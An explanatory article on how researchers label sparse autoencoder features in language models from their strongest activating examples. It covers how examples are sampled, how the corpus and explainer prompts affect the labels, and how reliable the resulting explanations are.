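# Explaining a sparse feature by what its strongest examples have in common

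## What is a sparse feature, and why is it explained by its strongest examples?

A sparse feature is a quantity that researchers extract from inside a neural network and that is zero on almost every input. When it is not zero, something in the input has presumably set it off. To find out what, researchers usually collect the inputs on which the feature is strongest and look for what those inputs have in common. They use the common content as the feature's label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code".

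In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. For feature 1M/3, they printed five snippets from the twenty texts that activate it most strongly. Two are complaints, one that every train line has to cross the same bridge and the other about delays caused by the underwater tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco. The other three are about the approaches to bridges and tunnels, a plan to continue north across an aqueduct, which failed when the money ran out, and the upkeep of the Transbay Tube, the rail tunnel under San Francisco Bay. Templeton and colleagues named the feature "transit infrastructure".

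"Transit infrastructure" is a sensible name, but the five snippets allow others. Two are complaints about a choke point, and two concern San Francisco Bay. All five mention some way of getting across or under an obstacle, which is narrower than transit infrastructure. The feature also responds strongly to trains, ferries and wormholes, and weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. Wormholes and through-holes fit "a passage through something" better than "transit infrastructure", but trains fit "transit infrastructure" better.

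### Tokens, neurons and mixed concepts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model has a vector for that token, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and the text before it. Researchers call these numbers the model's internal activations. Some are the outputs of neurons, the units in each layer's MLP block.

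Finding out what each neuron responds to proved difficult early on, because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an older image model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

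The superposition hypothesis is the leading explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of internal vectors, which is a particular combination of neurons. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and the overlaps between them do little harm because only a few concepts are present in any one text. Each neuron is then part of many directions, so it responds to many concepts. If the hypothesis is right, finding units that each represent one concept requires recovering the directions.

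Researchers again dispute whether neurons are really so mixed. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence. It estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, though Cammarata grants that the figure depends on what one counts as a single job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons have a single or dominant role and that some are genuinely polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured neurons and found them to be as sparse a set of units as learned features.

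Part of the disagreement is about whether to look at a neuron's inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds the word "John" to the model's output in two settings that look unrelated: questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pushes back with tests of 23 open models. It found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

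All this weakens the original case for learned features, but it does little to solve the problem of naming, because neurons have no labels either. People have mostly named neurons the same way, from the texts that activate them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned directions out of many. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. Let $x$ be an internal vector with $d$ numbers, and let the SAE have $n$ features, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. Then

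$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the vector, compares the result with $n$ learned patterns (the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$), and adds a bias to each comparison. ReLU then turns every negative result into zero. Entry $i$ of $z$ is the activation of feature $i$, which measures how strongly the feature responds at this token. The right-hand equation is the decoder. It multiplies each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the model's own space, by the activation of its feature and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original vector. A sparse feature is one such direction together with its activation.

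Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. Minimizing it alone could produce dense mixtures, in which thousands of features each contribute a little. The second term, the sum of the activations times a constant $\lambda$, penalizes every active feature, so the solution with the lowest total loss uses few of them. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

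"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors at the layer studied. The features therefore leave up to 35% of that variance unexplained.

Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest scores:

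$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big).$$

The penalty pulls all activations toward zero, even those that should be large, and its constant needs tuning. TopK lets the researcher set the number of active features directly, and Gao and colleagues found that it reconstructs better than the ReLU version at the same sparsity.

It also makes each feature's activation depend on its competitors. Suppose $k$ is 2 and four features score 5, 3, 2.9 and 0.4. The feature at 2.9 is inactive, but a slight rewording of the sentence could activate it in place of the feature at 3. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts on which a feature was active and counted how often it stayed active. In SAEs for the small model GPT-2, features that are active on between 0.5% and 5% of vectors stayed active 64.5% of the time at $k=32$ but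 only 49.7% at $k=128$, although reconstruction improved as $k$ grew. Some of these features may properly track wording, which a paraphrase changes. Still, a feature can look coherent on its strongest examples and turn off when someone paraphrases one of them.

### Why a feature has no name

Neither loss refers to meaning. The SAE is trained on vectors, without labels or a list of concepts to look for, and training produces a matrix. At that point, a feature is identified only by its position in the matrix, so 1M/3 is number 3 in the million-feature dictionary. Someone then has to work out what, if anything, each feature detects.

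A person can do this carefully for a few features. Bricken and colleagues had one annotator score features and neurons without knowing which were which, and the work was so slow that they stopped at 162. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features. Gao and colleagues later trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. About 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest Claude dictionary became active at least once, and one person spending a minute on each would need a hundred working years. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) had another language model read texts that activate a feature and write a short explanation. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

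A person or machine explaining a feature needs example texts, and there are good reasons to start with those that activate it most strongly. Random text is useless because the feature is inactive on nearly all of it. Weak activations are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data. Of the tokens that barely activated the feature, 25% were Arabic, compared with 98% of those that activated it above 5. Large activations also tend to have a larger effect on what the model does next, so a mistake about them matters more. However, a unit that responds to several things can appear to have a single theme if the reader sees only its strongest examples, so the explanation depends partly on which examples are chosen.

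### What the examples are supposed to prove

Behind a label such as "transit infrastructure" there is an inference:

1. The high-activation examples share a property P.
2. So the feature responds to P.
3. So the feature represents P in the model.

Any of the three claims can be false while the ones before it are true.

The strongest examples may have nothing in common that anyone can find. When Bricken and colleagues scored neurons and features, the median neuron received 0, which meant that the annotator could not even form a hypothesis, while features scored far higher. But a reader who expects the examples to share something may also imagine a pattern that isn't there.

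More often, the examples do share P, but the feature responds to something else that occurs with it. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". All its strong examples contain "stop", and the explanation "stop" scored high on an early automated test, but the feature doesn't activate on most uses of the word. Bricken and colleagues had a similar puzzle with three features that all fire on base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until they decoded the strings and found that it fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text.

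Abstract labels are especially prone to this problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that distinguished reasoning text from other text, then inserted a few tokens associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The features that activated had been firing on words that people use when they reason.

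To choose between rival explanations, researchers can write new texts for which the explanations predict different activations. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. It also fired on the same bug in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. Nor did it seem to be a typo feature, since it did not fire on the same misspelling in English prose but did fire on division by zero, where nothing is misspelled. They settled on the explanation "errors in code", but noted that they had not shown that the feature covers every kind of error.

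Even if the feature does respond to P, it may tell us little about the model. An SAE learns from vectors that reflect both the statistics of the text and the network's computation, so it could pick up regularities in the text that the network never uses. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by shuffling their model's weights, which destroys what it has learned, and training an SAE on the result. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The examples of a "file" feature share that token, and the feature responds to it, but it would be odd to say that the shuffled network represents files. Most of the features that weren't tied to a single token made no sense, which is some evidence that the intact model's richer features come partly from what the model has learned.

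People also want different things from an explanation. It can be a summary of the examples, which only has to describe those twenty texts correctly. It can also be a rule for when the feature fires, which has to hold for texts nobody has looked at. Paulo and colleagues take this second view and treat an explanation as a classifier that sorts activating from non-activating text.

An explanation can summarize a neuron's strongest examples well and still predict poorly when the neuron fires. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 GPT-2 neuron explanations that had scored very well on a small set of strongly activating and random texts. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on every input that fits the explanation and on no others. Precision, the share of fitting inputs that did activate the neuron,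 was 0.64. Recall, the share of activating inputs that the explanation covered, was 0.50.

An explanation can also describe what the feature does to the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and, when amplified, makes the model write about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest trade wars and bidding wars. An explainer that saw only the inputs could describe them perfectly without mentioning war. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they could find no simple description of the inputs that activate it. It activates where such a word is likely to come next, so the text before that point may not contain one.

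## Which examples are compared, and how does that choice shape the answer?

The five snippets behind the label "transit infrastructure" came from one corpus, and a different corpus, ranking method, or snippet length would have produced different snippets. Researchers make these choices before any person or language model looks for a common theme, and some of these choices change which theme the snippets share.

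### From a corpus to a list of snippets

A feature can fire only on what the corpus contains. Paulo and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a collection of web text, in blocks of 256 tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never fired. On the Pile, a mixed corpus that resembles the SAE's training data more closely, only 1% never fired. Lengthening the blocks to 1,024 tokens reduced the share of features that never fired from 15% to 5%, presumably because some features need more preceding text than a short block provides.

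The next step is to rank the snippets. Each snippet has an activation at every token, and the usual practice is to keep only the largest. If $a_t(x)$ is the feature's activation at token $t$ of snippet $x$, the snippet's rank depends on

$$A(x) = \max_t a_t(x),$$

and the $K$ snippets with the highest values become the high-activation examples. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the name MaxAct for the general strategy of picking the $K$ most activating texts. Under this rule, a snippet with activations 0, 0, 9, 0 outranks one with 6, 6, 6, 6. That suits a feature that responds to a particular word. It suits a feature for legal language less well, because the peak may fall on an arbitrary word of the contract.

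A feature's strongest activations can also have little to do with content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes 62 features in an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B that fire almost exclusively at the marker that opens every text. The strongest examples of such a feature share a position and perhaps nothing else. Paulo and colleagues discarded activations at this marker when they explained Gemma's features, because they had heard that the SAEs had not been trained on it.

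Researchers then cut a window around the peak. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating explanations, keeps up to 18 tokens on either side. Delisle and Tan keep the firing token and up to 32 tokens before it, while Paulo and colleagues use 32-token snippets in which the firing token can be anywhere. These models process text from left to right, so text after the firing token cannot have affected the activation. It may help the explainer see what the model was about to predict, but it can also suggest a theme unrelated to the activation. The explainer also never sees text before the window, which can have affected the activation. Paulo and colleagues found that slightly longer or shorter snippets made little difference to their explanations' scores, but they expect their method to do badly on features that depend on long contexts.

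Web text is repetitive, so a feature's ten strongest examples could be ten copies of the same cookie notice. *SAEVerbalizer* removes duplicate snippets, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing, and keeps at most 12 of the rest. This filter would still keep two copies of a notice with different dates, and an explainer might then give the notice's wording as the common theme.

More examples help up to a point. When Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 10, 20, 40 and 60 examples, the median accuracy of its explanations on one test was 0.71, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.73.

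The list can also include texts on which the feature is inactive. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave a language model ten random phrases that activate a feature and ten that do not, and asked it what was present in the activating ones. The inactive phrases show what is common in the corpus whether or not the feature is active. If every text comes from a forum about cars, "cars" describes both groups equally well, so it can't be what activates the feature.

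### The strongest examples or the whole range

A feature that fires on 0.1% of 10 million tokens fires 10,000 times. Its forty strongest examples are the top 0.4% of those activations, and they may not resemble the rest.

Paulo and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples matters on more than 500 features. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote explanations from examples chosen at random from all activating snippets, in equal numbers from different quantiles of activation strength, or only from the strongest activations. They then tested each explanation on 100 activating snippets, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. In the detection test, a second language model uses the explanation to decide which snippets activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In the embedding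 test, a small text-embedding model ranks snippets by their similarity to the explanation. The table gives median scores, where 0.5 is chance.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random activating snippets | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Snippets from each quantile | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Strongest snippets only | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

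Using only the strongest snippets lowered scores slightly, by two points on detection and three or four on fuzzing. Scores varied far more between features. On detection, the middle half of the features ranged from 0.62 to 0.82 with top examples and from 0.64 to 0.85 with quantiles. Top examples did best on the embedding test, though. Random and quantile sampling gave nearly the same results, which is unsurprising because a random draw of forty snippets takes about four from each tenth of the range.

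The difference is larger than the medians show. Explanations written from the top examples were too narrow. They were better at rejecting inactive text, but they recognized fewer of the activating snippets, and their accuracy fell faster as the activations got weaker.

The design of the test partly determines which way of choosing examples scores best. In an earlier comparison from July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, also found that top examples produce narrow explanations. The group pointed out that explanations should score higher when the explainer sees examples from the same distribution as the test examples. Both comparisons tested explanations across the whole range of activations, which favors sampling from that range. Paulo and colleagues note that this advantage would disappear in a test that used only the strongest activations. A researcher who cares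 mainly about strong activations has less reason to avoid top examples.

Explanations based only on a feature's top examples can be too narrow. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 on any text about food, plus 2 if the text mentions leftovers and another 2 if someone is enjoying the meal. The strongest texts reach 7 and have all three properties. These texts don't show that food alone is enough to activate the feature, so an explainer given only them may answer "people enjoying leftovers". A plain recipe doesn't fit that explanation, but it still activates the feature at 3. Explanations can also be too narrow when a feature has two unrelated meanings. If one meaning produces activations up to 10 and the other only up to 6, the second may never appear among the top examples.

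Paulo and colleagues report that an explainer given only the strongest examples of one feature described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Detection accuracy was 0.74 for the first explanation and 0.93 for the second. The weaker examples suggest that the feature responds at least partly to the letters "buff", which would be hard to guess from the strongest ones.

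In their second case, which used another feature, the top examples produced the better explanation. Given only those, the explainer wrote about food, eating and leftovers, and detection accuracy was 0.89. Given examples from the whole range, it wrote vaguely about tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity, and accuracy was 0.54, close to guessing. Weak activations can be mostly noise, as they were for the Arabic feature, and EleutherAI found this problem to be worse in small dictionaries. An explainer that tries to account for all of them can miss a pattern that is clear in the top examples.

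Sampling widely also doesn't prevent an explanation from being too broad. Gao and colleagues warn that random activations often suggest an obvious pattern that fits the feature's activations but also fits many texts that don't activate it. If the explanation for their "don't stop" feature is "stop", more activating examples won't help, because all of them contain the word. Only texts that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature can show that the explanation is wrong.

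### The same unit in different corpora

Before SAEs came into use, researchers at Google showed that a unit's strongest examples can have one clear theme in one corpus and a different clear theme in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

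This neuron was typical. For each of 25 neurons, the researchers annotated the ten sentences from each of four corpora that activated it most strongly. They knew which corpus each set of sentences came from, but not whether it contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples, compared with 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

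"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" also tested random directions in BERT's internal space, which there is no particular reason to think represent concepts. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of ten strongest sentences for these directions. A clear theme among a neuron's ten strongest sentences was therefore no evidence that the neuron was more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

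Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences, though they also allow for annotator error. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest in any direction are often close together and have something in common. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the farthest sentences differ from corpus to corpus. Pooling the corpora may not reveal this. For two corpora compared on the same neuron, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, a pooled top ten would come entirely from one corpus and show only its theme. Inspecting each corpus separately is safer, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several.

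Sparse features should be less prone to this illusion because they can stay at zero throughout a corpus that contains nothing they detect. A BERT neuron gives every sentence some value, so it has a top ten even in such a corpus. If a sparse feature does fire, it helps to compare the size of its activations across corpora, because a theme from a corpus where the feature peaks at 2 deserves less trust than one from a corpus where it peaks at 40.

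van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much the corpus matters for sparse features. They explained and scored the same features on the Pile, the web corpus C4, Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub, using SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Some features dropped out at the start: 258 of the sampled Pythia features had at least one activating example on the Pile, but only 215 did on Wikipedia.

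For the rest, van der Ben and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that every feature keeps its score whatever the corpus, and a value near 0 would mean that a feature's score on one corpus barely predicts its score on another. For detection, the most stable of their four tests overall, the value was 0.15 for Pythia and 0.41 for Apertus. Some of this instability may be legitimate, since a feature for programming syntax should do badly on Wikipedia. But scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

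The scores depended heavily on which examples happened to be drawn, so much of the disagreement may have nothing to do with the corpus. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same corpus, the values were just as poor or worse, at 0.18 and 0.07. When they reworded the explanation but kept the test examples fixed, the values were 0.82 and 0.93. The samples were fairly small, at 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens per corpus, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used.

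These results are compatible with the finding by Paulo and colleagues that the corpus hardly matters, with a median detection score of 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile. In the newer study, the mean detection score for Pythia was also stable, staying between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora, while the scores of individual features rose and fell. The study does not repeat the BERT result either. Its explanations stayed similar across conditions by automatic measures of text similarity, although these could easily miss the difference between a buffer and the letters "buff". The study shows that a single feature's score from a single draw is unreliable, but not that sparse features change their meaning between corpora.

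Examples can also be generated without a corpus. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put candidate tokens from the model's vocabulary into a very short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and recorded which ones activated the feature. They compared explanations based on these templates with explanations based on stored corpus examples for 100 features of Gemma-2-2B. The score combined how often new texts that fit the explanation activated the feature with how often near misses left it inactive. Template-based explanations initially scored 72.7%, and corpus-based ones 82.1%. After an AI agent tested and revised the explanations, the scores were 88.5% and 91.4%. The templates avoid the gaps in any one corpus, but a feature that needs a paragraph of context is unlikely to activate in such a short text.

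### A sampling protocol from 2026

Delisle and Tan's November 2026 study gives the explainer up to ten of each feature's strongest examples and five from each quartile of its nonzero activations. That makes at most thirty examples, about half of them from the strongest quarter. The top examples can make a theme clear, and the others can reveal that the theme is too narrow. All of them activate the feature, so none show where it is inactive.

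Delisle and Tan write explanations using one group of Wikipedia articles, about 500,000 tokens, and test them on a separate group of the same size, so an explanation that merely describes the articles it came from should score badly. They test each explanation on up to 50 activating examples from across the quartiles and 50 random inactive ones, with a harder set of inactive examples as an additional check. But both groups of articles come from Wikipedia, so an explanation could pass this test and still fail on novels or Quora questions, where neuron 221 seemed to mean something else.

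## How does a language model find the common thread?

Once researchers have chosen a feature's examples, they usually give them to a language model, the explainer, and ask for one short description. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how this process goes wrong, illustrates the task with a feature that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". To a person these are obviously typos, but an explainer that looked for a shared topic might answer with something like "keeping in touch by mail". The explainer has to work out, without being told, that the relevant pattern is in the spelling rather than the meaning.

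### From lists of numbers to marked text

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), before SAEs came into wide use. They had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 each text as a list, with each line showing one token followed by the neuron's activation, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.

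OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons, along with scores for how well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations from its explanation. More than 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Some of the low scores may be due to the neurons themselves, since no short phrase will score well for a neuron that is polysemantic or responds to something people have no word for.

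The list format makes the text hard to read. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, also from 2023, describes four prompts with simpler formats. One puts square brackets around strongly activating tokens, one lists those tokens after the text, one does both, and one does both and adds the activation values. EleutherAI's open-source pipeline for sparse features, released in July 2024, likewise keeps each snippet as running text and puts double angle brackets around the activating tokens. Researchers can leave weakly activating tokens unmarked, which helps with features that are active on many tokens. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

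Many people now see these explanations as labels on Neuronpedia, a public website whose search covers 50 million features and other vectors. The site offers OpenAI's prompt, an EleutherAI-style prompt called *eleuther acts top20*, and several of its own. One label from the EleutherAI-style prompt describes the suffix "-ers" in words for groups of people or things that do the same job, such as "manufacturers" and "insurers". In May 2025 the site also modified OpenAI's prompt to request shorter labels without padding such as "phrases related to", and named the new version *np_token-act-pair-logits*.

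### One prompt and its examples

In their prompt, Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer that the marked tokens are important and that the numbers after each snippet show how important each one is. They ask for a concise description of what the examples have in common, without a list of alternatives, and let the explainer ignore uninformative examples.

The prompt also contains demonstrations, which are small tasks with the answers filled in. One has three snippets, shown here with the marked tokens in bold.

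| Snippet | Activations of the marked tokens |
|---|---|
| and he was **over the moon** to find | over 5, the 6, moon 9 |
| we'll be laughing **till the cows come home**! | till 5, the 5, cows 8, come 8, home 8 |
| but really there's more **than meets the eye**! | than 5, meets 7, the 6, eye 8 |

The model answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The "common idioms" part is well supported, since all three marked phrases are idioms and they have no topic in common. The evidence for positive sentiment is weaker because three snippets will often share some second property by accident. A feature for idioms in general would also activate on "kicked the bucket", which this answer excludes.

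A longer version of the demonstration shows where the second half came from. It lists the marked phrases, notes that the surrounding words have nothing in common, and identifies the phrases as idioms. A final check for anything missed adds positive sentiment. The demonstration also states that activations are highest for the more common idioms, in the first and third snippets, but the numbers don't support this. The three peaks are 9, 8 and 8, and the second snippet has the highest average over the marked tokens. This is a teaching example rather than a finding about a real feature, but an explainer that imitates it may learn to add qualifications that the evidence doesn't require.

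### What each part of the prompt changes

Marking tokens shows the explainer where a feature is active, which is useful when only one token in 32 activates it. But it can also draw attention away from the other tokens. For the "don't stop" feature, the marked word may be "stop", but the feature also depends on the word before it. Jiang and colleagues therefore tell their explainer not to rely on the marked tokens alone and to read the ones before them too.

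Paulo and colleagues measured the effect of two other parts of the prompt, the activation values and an instruction to reason step by step. Every prompt included marked tokens, so the results don't isolate the effect of marking. The table gives median scores on the same three tests as before.

| Prompt | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation values | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
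| Without activation values | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The activation values raised two of the three medians by one point, which is very little compared with the differences between features.

In step-by-step reasoning, the explainer lists some marked words, notes what the surrounding text has in common, and then forms a hypothesis. This took much longer and did not improve any of the median scores. EleutherAI had found earlier that explainers tended to overthink, focus on irrelevant details and write vague explanations. Both groups used compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and EleutherAI suspected that the compression and model size were partly responsible. Current models are far better at reasoning and may not have this problem.

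Paulo and colleagues found that explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than Llama, scored about as well as those by Llama or a person. But they had developed the prompt with Llama, and they think Claude might have done better with a prompt developed for it.

Researchers can also tell the explainer which output tokens a feature promotes. At its last step, a language model multiplies its internal vector by a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Applying the same step to a feature's direction $v_f$ gives

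$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f),$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model performs before the multiplication. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most. This calculation needs no example texts, but it ignores anything that later layers do with the feature.

For some features, the promoted tokens are the only useful clue. EleutherAI describes a feature in the small model Pythia that activates on a mix of function words and punctuation marks, in which Llama could find no pattern. When Llama was given the tokens the feature promotes, "her", "she" and "herself", it revised its explanation to include female pronouns. Promoted tokens can also make a label more precise when it already looks reasonable. On Neuronpedia, one feature is labeled "phrases related to types or categories", but the tokens it promotes include "reputable", "inexpensive", "pros"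 and "disadvantages", which together suggest a buying guide.

It is less clear whether promoted tokens help in general. EleutherAI found that this kind of extra information did not significantly improve scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a benefit when they gave GPT-4o mini both a feature's five strongest sentences and information about the feature's effect on the output. In one test, a second model wrote sentences to fit the explanation, and the researchers checked whether these activated the feature more than neutral sentences did. In the other, a judge model tried to match the explanation to text that the model being studied had produced with the feature amplified. For Gemma 2, combining the two kinds of evidence improved results on both tests by 6% to 10% over the best single kind.

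The number of examples may explain some of the disagreement, because a list of promoted tokens adds more to five example sentences than to forty. The first test may also favor longer explanations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that more detail gives the second model more chances to include a token that activates the feature.

They also manually compared explanations based on examples with explanations based on promoted tokens for 100 features. The two were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For another 23, they described different aspects of the feature, and for the remaining 23, the explanation based on promoted tokens described the same concept more generally. An explainer given both kinds of evidence therefore often has to combine them or choose between them.

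### What decides the label

The explainer reads 40 snippets and returns one phrase, which doesn't show how it weighed them. If the explainer is allowed to ignore uninformative examples, its phrase may fit 38 of the snippets or only 20, and a reader can't tell which from the phrase alone. The phrase also doesn't show whether the explainer relied most on the marked words, the surrounding text or the promoted tokens.

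Two language models given the same prompt can label the same feature very differently. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* prompt provides 24 tokens around each activation peak and the ten tokens the feature most promotes. With this prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled a Gemma 2 feature "con", while GPT-4.1 nano labeled it "science/tech". The sample text shown for the feature describes a study population that was "non-consecutively included". The first label refers to three letters of a word and the second to the subject of the text, so they predict activations on almost entirely different inputs.

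Labels for a GPT-2 neuron on Neuronpedia differ almost as much. GPT-4 Turbo labeled it as responding to names of people and places. GPT-5, given the same type of prompt, labeled it as responding to one particular basketball player and to repeated numerals. Neither label has a score. Other disagreements are mild. For a feature of Llama 3.1 8B, one Neuronpedia label is about sentences that explain a document's purpose, and another is about explanatory or instructional text more broadly.

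A label occasionally includes some of the explainer's evidence by accident. When OpenAI's model o3 labeled a GPT-2 feature "photo captions", it left in a note that the promoted tokens were mostly photography terms. But the reason a model gives may not be what produced its answer. Removing the examples one at a time and checking when the label changes would be a more direct test. With forty examples, this would take forty more requests per feature and raise the estimated cost from $200 to about $8,000 per million features. It would also need repeated runs, because an explainer can word its answer differently for the same examples.

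An explainer may also find a pattern where there is none. Paulo and colleagues ran their pipeline on an SAE with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting explanations had median scores of 0.54 on detection and 0.55 on fuzzing, barely above the 0.51 for explanations assigned at random. The low scores show that these explanations were nearly useless, but many labels in public use have no scores.

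Neuronpedia accidentally stored an explainer's reasoning in place of a label for one feature of a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. The text shows how the explainer, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, searched for a pattern using Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* prompt. The strongest tokens included "Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked", "time" and "DIAG". The reasoning first proposes pairs of a specific word and its expected continuation. It then proposes declarations of a requirement, an occurrence or a state, rejects this as too abstract, and returns to the pairs, which are still under review when the text breaks off. It also repeats the rules for the label, which call for 3 to 20 words, a specific pattern and no lists. None of these rules allows the answer that there is no pattern. If the text had run a little longer, one of these guesses might well have become the label, with no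 sign of how doubtful it was.

### Letting the explainer decline

Some recent prompts allow the explainer to answer that it found no clear explanation. The prompt in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) calls for the answer "Uninterpretable" when the evidence is incoherent, and for a low confidence rating when the evidence is weak or contradictory. But it also instructs the explainer to isolate "the single common thread that explains every activation", which presupposes that such a thread exists.

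Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, have the language model check for a common thread as a separate step before it writes a label. They study a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector, so each feature has one activation per sentence, not one per token. They give GPT-4o mini a feature's strongest sentences with their activations, and it must check whether the sentences have a strong connection in meaning, grammar or use. If the sentences are about unrelated topics and have no common thread, it must answer "Unlabelable". They also instruct it not to force a label onto a weak pattern, and it can classify the feature as noise or as polysemantic.

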